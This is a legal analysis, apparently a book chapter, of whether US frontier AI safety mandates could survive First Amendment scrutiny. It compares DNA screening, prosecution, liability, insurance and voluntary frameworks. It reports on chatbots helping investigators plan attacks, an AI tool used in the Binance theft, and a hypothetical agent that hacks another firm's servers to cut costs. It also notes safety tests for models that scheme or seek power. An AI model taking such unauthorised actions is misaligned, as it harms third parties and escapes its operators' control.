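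The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not cover privately funded labs, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The buyers who most need screening can therefore choose a supplier that doesn't screen, much as someone who wants to misuse a chatbot can choose one without a filter.

Biosecurity experts see other gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article drawing on a report in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that a determined buyer could exploit its minimum order length. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only in the United States, leaves older DNA-printing machines in circulation, and does not address ways of altering DNA without synthesizing it from scratch.

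Supporters of screening have modest expectations for the next few years. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030: more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those would catch a particular order, 72% of all suppliers would stop it. An attacker needs only one of the other 28%, so another target is to keep bad actors from learning which suppliers are lax.

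A court might still accept universal screening as an alternative, even though Congress has not required it. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could be the basis for a law covering every supplier. A federal regulator defending a ban on models that help with biological weapons would have to prove that universal screening would stop fewer attacks than the ban. Gronvall's objections to screening would help the regulator, but they do not compare it with a ban, and nobody seems to have measured which stops more attacks. California would have a better answer, since it cannot pass a national law and a buyer could avoid a California law by having the order shipped to Nevada.

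Vaccines protect potential victims directly, and Gronvall wants more funding for them and for hospital preparedness. Both would also reduce the damage from natural outbreaks, and neither burdens speech. But a vaccine for a new pathogen may come only after people have started to fall ill.

Software patching, the repair of known flaws, looks even more like a household filter because the owner of the computer installs the patch. It also gives developers a good argument against restricting models. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A rule that withheld such models could therefore make patching less effective as an alternative to the rule.

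Patching also has the slumber party problem. A hospital's patients cannot update its computers, but they suffer if it falls behind. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* relays a recommendation from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* to strengthen critical infrastructure, and a warning that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace. A state could accept the recommendation and still defend its mandate with evidence on how long hospitals and utilities take to install patches, and how quickly a model can find and exploit the flaws in the meantime.

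## Prosecuting people who misuse AI

A developer could also argue that the state should punish people who misuse AI models instead of restricting the companies that build them. Prosecution would take nothing away from users who obey the law, and most of the necessary criminal laws already exist. This argument helped defeat the Massachusetts buffer zone in *McCullen* and the suicide provision of Arkansas's Act 901.

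### Litterers and wiretappers

The principle goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schneider v. State* (1939). Los Angeles, Milwaukee and Worcester, Massachusetts, had banned people from handing out leaflets in the street because recipients often dropped them. In Worcester, police arrested people for handing out notices of a protest meeting after about thirty of the notices ended up on the ground. The Court held that the cities could punish whoever dropped the paper, but had to bear the remaining cost of cleaning the streets in order to protect free speech. It struck down Milwaukee's ban too, even though police there arrested leafleters only when litter followed.

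The fourth case resembles pre-deployment approval. Irvington, New Jersey, required house-to-house canvassers to get a permit from the police chief, who had to fingerprint applicants and turn away anyone not of good character. The town said it was preventing fraud. The Court answered that the town could prosecute fraud and trespass, and that the permit requirement wasn't justified even if prosecution was "less efficient and convenient." Taken literally, this is even harder on the government than the usual strict scrutiny, under which an alternative must work at least as well as the law. But the stakes in *Schneider* were litter and petty fraud, and a court would probably tolerate much less inefficiency in preventing a pandemic.

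The U.S. Supreme Court applied the principle to a more serious crime in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). In 1993, during a pay dispute between teachers and a Pennsylvania school board, somebody illegally recorded a phone call in which the union's president talked about blowing off board members' front porches. The head of a local taxpayers' group received the tape and gave it to a radio host named Vopper, who played it on the air. Federal law forbade people to disclose a recording they had reason to know was made illegally. The Court ruled for Vopper 6 to 3, even though it considered the law content-neutral. It wrote that "the normal method of deterring unlawful conduct" is to punish the person who engages in it (quoted in FIRE's *Bartnicki v. Vopper*).

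Nobody ever identified the wiretapper, so the normal method had failed in this case. This did not persuade the majority, because investigators had known who made the recording in nearly all the other reported cases. The majority also saw no evidence that Congress had banned disclosure because wiretappers were hard to identify, or that the ban reduced wiretapping. A state defending a frontier AI safety mandate should therefore collect evidence that people who misuse models are hard to catch, that lawmakers acted for that reason, and that the mandate would reduce misuse.

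The ruling may also be narrower than it sounds. It would not have had a majority without Justices Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor. Breyer wrote in a concurrence, which O'Connor joined, that the ruling covered broadcasters who had acted lawfully and information of unusual public concern, namely a threat of physical harm. Instructions for growing a pathogen would create such a threat rather than warn people of one, as the tape did.

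### The crimes that already exist

Most of the relevant federal crimes do not mention AI, because they apply whatever tools the offender used.

| Misuse | Existing federal crimes | How they apply before anyone is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Developing, acquiring or possessing a biological or chemical weapon, with similar laws for nuclear and radiological ones | Possession is enough, as is an attempt or conspiracy |
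| Instructions for weapons | Teaching someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, knowing or intending that they will use it for a violent crime | The teaching is the crime |
| Hacking | Breaking into a computer, or damaging one, without authorization | Attempts and conspiracies count |
| Fraud | Wire fraud and identity theft | A fraudulent scheme is a crime even if no victim pays |

Developing a biological weapon is a federal crime punishable by up to life in prison. California has its own laws against weapons of mass destruction and hacking, so it could not argue that only federal prosecutors can act. These laws rarely apply to developers, who do not normally know or intend that a particular user will commit a violent crime.

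Prosecution can deter misuse only if the authorities can identify and reach the offender, the offender cares about the penalty, and the public can bear the harm until the trial.

### Identifying the offender

Help with planning an attack is easy to find. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. According to DW, the watchdog group Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases, and 32% of the requests produced usable information. A real attacker could begin with similar conversations, and police would often learn about them only if the developer noticed and reported them.

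Developers sometimes notice misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes banning Russian accounts that promoted a dubious think tank. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered another Russian group and an Iranian one. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that OpenAI shared information on both groups with the authorities.

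However, tracing an account to a country does not identify a suspect. The Russians in the October case hid their location, operated through a fake persona called Mia Clark and wrote reports for a superior whom OpenAI could not identify. OpenAI could punish them only by closing their accounts. Propaganda is also a poor stand-in for weapons work, since it falls far short of catastrophic harm and some of it may be legal. Identifying suspects would be harder with an open-weight model, because a person who runs one at home leaves no conversation for the developer to find.

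The 2001 anthrax letters better show how hard it can be to solve a biological attack. They killed five people in the United States. The FBI spent almost seven years investigating before its main suspect, a government scientist, killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him.

### Reaching the offender, and the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, within days. North Korea denies it. If the FBI is right, bringing the hackers to trial will be harder than identifying their group was, because North Korea will not hand over hackers who work for its government.

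US prosecutors have been charging North Korean hackers since 2018, but the thefts have grown. The FBI holds the North Korean group TraderTraitor responsible for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from another company in April 2026. Greig reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put the average loss per North Korean attack at $50 million in 2021 and $185 million in 2026. Freezing the stolen money may not hurt the hackers either. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks them, says TraderTraitor quickly sells what it steals to Chinese money launderers, who then bear the risk of losing it.

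How much AI contributed is less clear. The day after the theft, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, quoted Eric Schiffer, who saw it as a sign of a coming wave of AI hacking. Binance had not yet published its findings. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarizes the company's later report:

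- In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who his colleagues were.
- In September, they invited another engineer to interview for a job at a company that did not exist, and hid malware in the coding test.
- On October 20, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers.
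- Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script and needed only four minutes to drain 233 million units of the currency XRP.

Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the only new element was using the victim's own AI. He said the other steps were traditional and "none of it required a model." Segal's view is more convincing than Schiffer's because it draws on the findings. Even the laundering, which moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, probably ran on ordinary automation with people supervising it.

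A state should therefore cite the theft as evidence that prosecutors cannot reach some hackers, not that frontier models are dangerous. The loss far exceeded California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, but California counts a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, and people directed this one. A better example of AI's contribution is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, whose members prosecutors are no more likely to bring to trial than the thieves.

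The Binance theft is most useful for defending a duty to protect model weights. Hackers who can spend five months working their way into an exchange could do the same to an AI developer, and the threat of prison would be no more likely to deter them there. The duty also burdens little or no speech.

### Offenders who don't fear prison, and harm that can't wait

Some people who misuse AI do not expect to survive. In May 2025, Guy Bartkus died while bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors charged a man they accused of sending him chemicals, but that man died in custody before trial.

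Terrorist groups can be equally indifferent to danger. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how a faction of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a movie so that its fighters could clear trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump. A longer prison sentence would do little to deter recruits like these. The group still uses AI for conventional warfare, although some former members said it had considered mass-casualty weapons.

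Prosecution probably deters plenty of ordinary fraud, and people can wait for a trial more easily when the harm is financial. By November 3, companies and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the Binance money, and the exchange had promised to cover its customers' losses. Nobody can restore the lives lost in an epidemic. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, cites a New York Times report that public chatbots gave biosecurity experts detailed suggestions on obtaining genetic material, assembling pathogens and releasing them in public places. If someone carried out such a plan, a conviction would come too late for the victims.

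### Harm without a criminal

Sometimes there may be nobody to prosecute. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to reduce its computing costs, and the agent breaks into another firm's servers to use them for free. The federal hacking law requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. The company did not ask for a break-in and may not know that one happened. The developer did not intend it either, and the agent itself cannot be imprisoned because it is software.

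*Bartnicki* is little help to a challenger when there is no one to punish, because the normal method of deterrence is to punish the wrongdoer. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes harms of this kind. A challenger could propose a new crime of recklessly releasing a dangerous model, but that would amount to a duty of care with prison as the penalty, which is hardly milder than a mandate with fines. Civil suits against the developer would be a more serious alternative.

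The state would still need evidence that the danger is real. It would have to rely on tests and smaller incidents unless a model had already caused a catastrophe by itself.

### When courts allow rules for someone else

The Supreme Court has sometimes let legislatures restrict people other than the main offender. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it upheld a ban on selling sexual images of children, even by sellers who had no part in making them. The Court reasoned that the abusers worked in secret but sellers had to find customers, so punishing sellers might be the only practical way to stop the abuse. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it let a state punish people for possessing such images at home, partly because the trade had moved underground after *Ferber*. It did so even though it had protected private possession of ordinary obscenity in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which Barthold cites to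 support a right to use a chatbot at home.

The Court refused to extend this reasoning in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), a separate case from the *Ashcroft* ruling on filters. Congress had also banned images that only appeared to show children, such as computer-generated pictures. The government argued that abusers could use the images to seduce children, that the images encouraged abuse, and that realistic fakes made it harder to prosecute people for real images. The Court answered that making these images harmed no child, and that any later abuse depended on someone else's decision to commit a crime, which the state could punish directly. It also held that Congress could not ban lawful images to make it easier to prosecute people for unlawful ones.

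Frontier developers resemble the sellers in *Ferber* in one important way, since they are few and easy to find while attackers hide. But the images in *Ferber* were records of a crime and had almost no value as speech, whereas most of what a language model writes is useful and harmless. A user also has to decide to build a weapon before the model's help hurts anyone. A duty to withhold a model therefore looks more like the law the Supreme Court struck down in 2002. The state could distinguish its mandate from that law by proving a closer link between the speech and the crime, for example with experiments on how much a model improves a novice's chances of growing a pathogen.

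Barthold adds an objection from *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court threw out a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law did not require proof that he knew what was in it. A bookseller who could go to prison for any book on the shelves would stock fewer books, which would burden readers too. An AI developer facing vague liability for its users' crimes might similarly make its models refuse far too many requests. A duty to run specified tests carries less of this risk because the developer knows in advance how to comply.

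### Charging people before the attack

A challenger's best reply is that prosecutors do not have to wait for an attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Butler County Man Charged with Receiving a Firearm and Ammunition* (2026) concerns a 21-year-old from Pennsylvania accused of intending to commit terrorism for the Islamic State. Prosecutors could charge him just for receiving the gun with reason to believe that it would be used for such a crime. They could bring the same charge whether or not a suspect had consulted a chatbot.

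In August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack with AI's help. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, a paper from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), opens with the case. The ICCT, a think tank in The Hague, has counted at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

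The reply works better for biological weapons than for hacking. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials, equipment and time, so police have more chances to find evidence, and possessing the finished weapon is a crime. A hacker may need only a computer. In either case, police can't act early if nobody tells them about the plot. A duty on developers to report dangerous users would therefore support prosecution rather than replace it, though it would raise serious privacy concerns.

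AP's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that on December 3 a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to expand their safeguards. A state could cite this as evidence that the officials who would prosecute misuse do not think prosecution is enough. But the coalition was writing about shootings and suicides, and it was urging companies to act, not defending a mandate.

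If a state has never charged anyone under its own weapons or hacking laws, a challenger will compare it to Massachusetts in *McCullen*. Few or no prosecutions for AI-assisted weapons work could mean that the threat of prison already deters people, that hardly anyone has tried, or that offenders have escaped notice. Only the last would help the state, and under strict scrutiny the state would lose if it could not show which explanation was true. It could strengthen its case before any lawsuit by enforcing its existing laws and keeping a record of suspects it could not identify or reach.

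## Liability after harm or approval before release

A developer could also propose that the state let it release any model without permission and make it compensate anyone the model harms. This is the most obvious alternative to pre-deployment approval, because for nearly a century US courts have preferred punishing speakers after they speak to making them get permission first. But the threat of damages is a weak deterrent for a company that could never pay for the worst harm it might cause.

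### A scandal sheet and a secret history

In the autumn of 1927, the Minneapolis paper *The Saturday Press* ran nine issues that accused the police chief and other officials of protecting or tolerating gangsters. Minnesota law let a judge shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge banned this one permanently. Its publisher, Jay Near, risked up to a year in jail if he resumed publishing and could not satisfy the court that the new issues were acceptable. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law by 5 votes to 4. The officials could still sue for libel, and the Court called punishment after publication "the appropriate remedy."

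An AI regulator would want to argue that liability after harm works less well than approval before release. Minnesota had already tried this kind of argument in defending a prior restraint on the press. Its supreme court had said that libel prosecutions did little to suppress scandal, partly because the victims seldom went to court. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted this and still ruled against the state. Proving that a less restrictive measure works less well can save a law under strict scrutiny, but it may not be enough to save a prior restraint.

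The opinion did list exceptions, such as allowing a government at war to stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships. If the enemy sank a ship, winning a lawsuit against the newspaper would not bring back the soldiers, and a state could say the same about people killed by an engineered virus. But banning publication of a sailing date suppresses a single fact, while banning a language model also stops many harmless uses.

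In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the government asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US policy in Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court said in a few sentences that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against it and that the government had not overcome that presumption, but it did not say what would have been enough.

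Mark and Scher read the test as whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation. Those words come from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, which only one other justice joined, and not from the Court's opinion. This probably doesn't help a regulator much, since several of the other justices who sided with the newspapers were even stricter than Stewart.

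### What a licensing scheme needs

The main precedent on licensing schemes is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required theaters to submit every film to a board of censors. Freedman, a Baltimore exhibitor, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it admitted that the film would have received a license.

The Court reversed the conviction because the board had no deadline, and an exhibitor who was refused a license had to sue and could not show the film in the meantime. In the only reported case that gave the timing, a first ruling took four months and the final victory on appeal took six. The Court also doubted that a board whose "business is to censor" would respect free expression as much as a judge would. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case.

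*Freedman* allows a state to screen films in advance under three conditions:

- The censor has to prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a short period fixed by law, the censor must either grant the license or go to court to stop the showing. Any temporary ban must be as brief as possible.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The U.S. Supreme Court has enforced these conditions strictly. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, it struck down Chicago's film licensing scheme because the scheme did not guarantee a prompt ruling from a judge. In 1975, it applied the same conditions to live theater after a board in Chattanooga, Tennessee, refused to let a promoter stage the musical *Hair* in a city auditorium.

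A legislature could easily write deadlines and court hearings into an approval scheme for AI models. Proving that the restricted speech is unprotected would be much harder. Film censors were looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, but most of a model's output would be protected speech even if officials proved the model dangerous. The state would therefore need to follow the *Freedman* procedures and also satisfy strict scrutiny, most likely by allowing release once the developer blocks the dangerous answers.

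Mark and Scher are more optimistic and think such safeguards could save a licensing scheme. They point out that a content-neutral scheme would not need the safeguards. In their view, safety tests check for dangerous conduct, such as a model seeking power or scheming against its developer, not for forbidden opinions. They contrast such tests with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests.

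Mark and Scher think courts would apply a much harsher test to a law that automatically made certain AI research secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does with certain nuclear research. Such a law could forbid scientists to publish their own findings. Mark and Scher call this a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government could point to what atomic bombs had done when it defended nuclear secrecy, but in September 2025 they saw no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. They found only one case that directly tested nuclear secrecy, over a 1979 order against a magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb, and it never reached the Supreme Court.

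Their distinction between the two schemes is sensible but easy to overstate. *Freedman* concerned a licensing scheme, and the Court applied the same heavy presumption to it. Courts treat licensing more leniently only if the state has built in the safeguards. A developer with a harmless model could probably challenge the whole scheme without waiting for a refusal, since the Court let Freedman do so even though he never applied for a license and would have received one.

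### When the harm is larger than the company

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) used a mathematical model of accidents to show why liability can fail to prevent them. A company can't lose more than it has. If it might cause $100 billion of harm but has only $20 billion, it will treat the accident as if it would cost $20 billion, and so take too little care.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, states the problem compactly. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that care, *h* the harm and *y* the company's assets. Society wants the company to choose the *x* that minimizes

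*x* + *p(x)h*,

but the company will choose the *x* that minimizes

*x* + *p(x)* min(*y*, *h*).

The two are the same if the company can pay for all the harm. If it can't, it undervalues every reduction in risk.

Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm falls from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, so society gains $2.5 billion from the $1 billion measure. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can lose only that much, so it would be spending $1 billion to cut its own expected loss from $0.2 billion to $0.1 billion.

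The result also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability (unrelated to strict scrutiny), a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability. The table shows how much the developer would save by taking the $1 billion measure, assuming a court would treat the measure as proper care.

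| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

The measure starts to pay for itself once a developer has $200 billion in assets under strict liability, or $100 billion under negligence. A state could use this kind of calculation in court. The state would need only the developers' accounts and a defensible estimate of the harm, though the estimate would be harder to obtain.

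Challengers could fairly reply that the richest developers, such as Google, could pay for a very large disaster, which makes the state's argument weakest for some of the companies that frontier laws cover. The argument is strongest for a startup with a dangerous model and little money, but SB 53's revenue threshold exempts such a company from the heavier duties. California's definition of a catastrophe begins at $1 billion in property damage, which many large developers could afford, so the state would have to base its case on much bigger disasters than the smallest ones its law covers.

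Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four things to consider when choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. AI developers usually understand their own models better than officials do, which favors liability. Regulation is the better choice to the extent that a developer couldn't pay or might escape a lawsuit. Victims of an epidemic, for example, might never learn that a model had helped to cause it, or which model it was.

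*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. That is good advice for a legislature, but after *Ashcroft* a state facing strict scrutiny should still try to prove that its mandate alone would prevent more harm than liability alone.

### Insurance and near misses

A challenger could propose fixing the shortcomings of liability by requiring every frontier developer to buy insurance. In the example, a fair premium for $500 billion of coverage would be $5 billion without the safety measure and $2.5 billion with it. The developer would then spend $1 billion on the measure to save $2.5 billion in premiums.

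Liability insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the developer does. Shavell showed that a fully insured company would then take no care, not even the cheap precautions it would take without insurance to protect its own assets. An insurer would have to inspect the developer's safety tests and security, using the same evaluation methods that regulators are still developing.

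Insurers also probably would not sell $500 billion of coverage. A state could require less, and Shavell notes that the best requirement may well be below the full harm, because some people engaged in worthwhile activities could not afford the premium. But the developer in the example needs to have about $200 billion at stake before the safety measure is worth its cost. If it had $20 billion of its own, it would still have to buy roughly $180 billion of coverage.

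Compulsory insurance would also be a mandate, and perhaps not much milder than requiring approval before release. A developer that could not find an insurer could not release its model, so the insurer would effectively grant the approval, without the deadlines or judicial review that *Freedman* requires. A federal judge faced a smaller version of this problem in 1978 and struck down a rule in Skokie, Illinois, that required marchers to carry $350,000 of insurance, because the neo-Nazi group that wanted to march could not buy it.

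Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a different fix, punitive damages for near misses. If a model causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the jury would also make the developer pay for the larger risk. The developer would then pay for some of that risk while it still had money.

Suppose near misses are ten times as likely as the catastrophe, and the same $1 billion measure cuts their chance from 10% to 5%. The measure already saves the developer $0.1 billion in expected liability for the catastrophe, so it must save another $0.9 billion to cover its cost. Damages of $18 billion per near miss would be enough, since 5% of $18 billion is $0.9 billion, and a company with $20 billion could pay them.

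A court might not uphold an $18 billion punitive award for a near miss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's actual damages would be constitutional. If the near miss did $100 million of damage, the award would be 180 times the actual damages. A legislature could instead set a fixed fine for near misses, but that would be another frontier mandate. Both punitive damages and fines depend on someone discovering the near miss, which is much more likely if developers must report incidents.

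### Damages restrict speech too

A court should recognize that liability can also deter speech. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury had awarded $500,000 to a city commissioner over a civil rights advertisement that contained several small errors. The Supreme Court reversed the award, reasoning that the fear of damages can silence people as effectively as the fear of prosecution. It noted that the award was a thousand times the maximum fine for criminal libel in Alabama. Since then, a public official suing for libel has had to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

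*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the closest precedent for harmful instructions. Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. James Perry followed much of its advice when he murdered three people in Maryland in 1993, and the victims' relatives sued Paladin. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a trial. Paladin later settled.

That ruling is less useful against an AI developer than it sounds, because Paladin had agreed, to get a quick decision on the speech question, that the court could assume it intended to help criminals. No AI developer would agree to that, and few if any have such an intention. Courts have been much less willing to hold publishers liable for carelessness. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms, but another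 federal appeals court would not hold the publisher liable.

These cases make it hard for a challenger to claim that liability is both effective and harmless to speech. If a model's answers get the same protection as a book, victims may be able to win only by proving that the developer intended the harm, and liability would do little to make careless developers more careful. If careless developers have to pay, liability becomes a better alternative but also burdens more speech, because developers, like the bookseller in *Smith v. California*, would have a reason to offer less.

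Liability burdens speech less than an approval scheme does, because the public can use the model while courts consider a particular injury, and someone has to prove that the injury happened. But liability may not burden speech less than a duty to run specified tests, since that duty doesn't keep the model's answers from anyone.

The best-known lawsuits against AI developers do not resolve this question. Most concern suicides, including the Florida case against Character.AI, which the company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions before he killed her. That case is closer to the harms that frontier laws address because the victim was not the user. But a case about one killing would reveal little about how courts would handle a pandemic with thousands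 of victims and no clear record of how it began.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October 2026, on the same day Cantwell published her principles, a House Democrat released a draft bill meant to make such lawsuits easier. A state could cite the draft as a sign that existing liability is too weak, while a developer could cite it as a ready-made alternative to a safety mandate.

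Suing before the harm happens is not a realistic substitute either. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers doubt that a lawsuit could stop an AI disaster in advance. Federal courts usually require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, and the general risk of a future catastrophe would rarely qualify.

### Between permission and damages

A legislature has options between requiring full approval and relying on lawsuits after a disaster. The designs in the table differ mainly in what happens if officials do nothing.

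| Design | If officials do nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The developer has to keep waiting | Hardest to defend as a prior restraint |
| Notice and a waiting period | The developer may release the model when the period ends | Delays harmless models too |
| Power to block, with prompt court review | The developer may release the model at once | Officials may discover the danger too late |
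| Duty of care, enforced afterwards | The developer may release the model at once | The standard may be vague |

US drug law has used a version of the waiting period. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) recounts how Congress passed a law in 1938 after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people the year before. The law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to object to a new drug, and the manufacturer could normally sell it if the agency did not. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the agency's positive approval. Salvador presents this history as showing that the regulator needed more power, and a state could use it to argue that waiting periods fail. But drug companies were not claiming a right to speak, and a court would probably want evidence that a short waiting period had failed for AI before it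 accepted an approval scheme.

The length of the review period would matter a great deal, because a delay of several months could erase most of a developer's lead over competitors. The state should therefore be able to explain its deadline by showing how long the necessary tests take. *Freedman* suggested that exhibitors could submit a film well before its opening date, so that any dispute would end by then. Developers could similarly submit a model while they were still preparing to release it.

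A power to block particular models burdens less speech, since most releases would go ahead without delay. Whether it survives a constitutional challenge could depend on who has to go to court. The Senate draft seems to require the company to do so, though Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports only that federal courts would be involved. If officials could block a model on their own and the developer had to sue, the scheme would repeat one of the faults in Maryland's. Requiring the government to ask a judge for the order would be constitutionally safer.

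A power to block an AI model's release works best alongside a duty to test the model. Judges can act quickly when they have to. The encyclopedia entry *New York Times Co. v. United States* notes that the Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case 17 days after the first article appeared. But those judges were deciding whether newspapers could print existing documents. A judge reviewing an AI model would need experts to test it and explain the results, and the government could not collect that evidence in time unless it already had access to the model.

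A duty of care does not stop anyone from releasing a model, so it is not a prior restraint in the usual sense. The government could also enforce it before a catastrophe occurs. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), US senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps. Such a demand would be much closer to an inspection than to a license if the developer could release its model while the secretary reviewed the proof.

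Enforcing the duty before any harm occurs would also address the problem that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. If regulators caught half of the developers that skipped the $1 billion safety measure, a fine of $2 billion would make skipping it unprofitable, and a company with $20 billion could pay. SB 53's maximum fine is far smaller, at $1 million per violation. A challenger could use Shavell's reasoning to argue that such a fine would hardly deter a company willing to ignore $0.1 billion in expected damages. California could reply that companies usually obey clear legal duties for reasons other than money, such as their reputation. But developers have the same reasons to avoid causing a catastrophe, so the state would need evidence that they respond more to a specific duty than to the threat of a lawsuit.

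## Voluntary safety frameworks and proof that they fall short

The largest AI developers have already publicly promised to do much of what frontier AI safety mandates require. A developer challenging a mandate could therefore propose that the state rely on voluntary frameworks, which are safety policies and commitments that companies adopt without being legally required to. Few, if any, measures would burden speech less. But the state can draw on more than three years of experience with such promises to argue that they fall short.

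### What companies promised and what anyone could check

| Measure | What it covers | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, from July 2023 | Eight promises, including testing for weapons and hacking risks, protecting unreleased weights and reporting on safety | Whatever the companies publish |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publishing a safety framework by February 2025, and withholding a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits | Whether a framework exists |
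| Company frameworks, from 2023 | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that go with them | The text and its revisions |
| Limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Keeping a model with strong hacking abilities from the public | Who can use the model |
| Executive order, June 2, 2026 | Letting federal agencies examine a model up to 30 days early | Very little, since the benchmarks are classified |
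| Anthropic's pauses, November 30, 2026 | Delaying one training run and holding back new releases | Releases, but not training |

The government created no way to monitor the White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first seven signatories made promises only about models more powerful than any then available. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. This helps a state defend a safety mandate today, because it suggests that even the signatories regarded their promises as a stopgap.

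The sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul commitments made more specific promises, including to publish a safety framework by a deadline and to withhold dangerous models. Anyone could see that xAI had published only a draft framework by the deadline and then missed its own date for the final version. It is much harder to check whether a company would withhold a dangerous model, because the company itself decides whether the model has crossed the limit.

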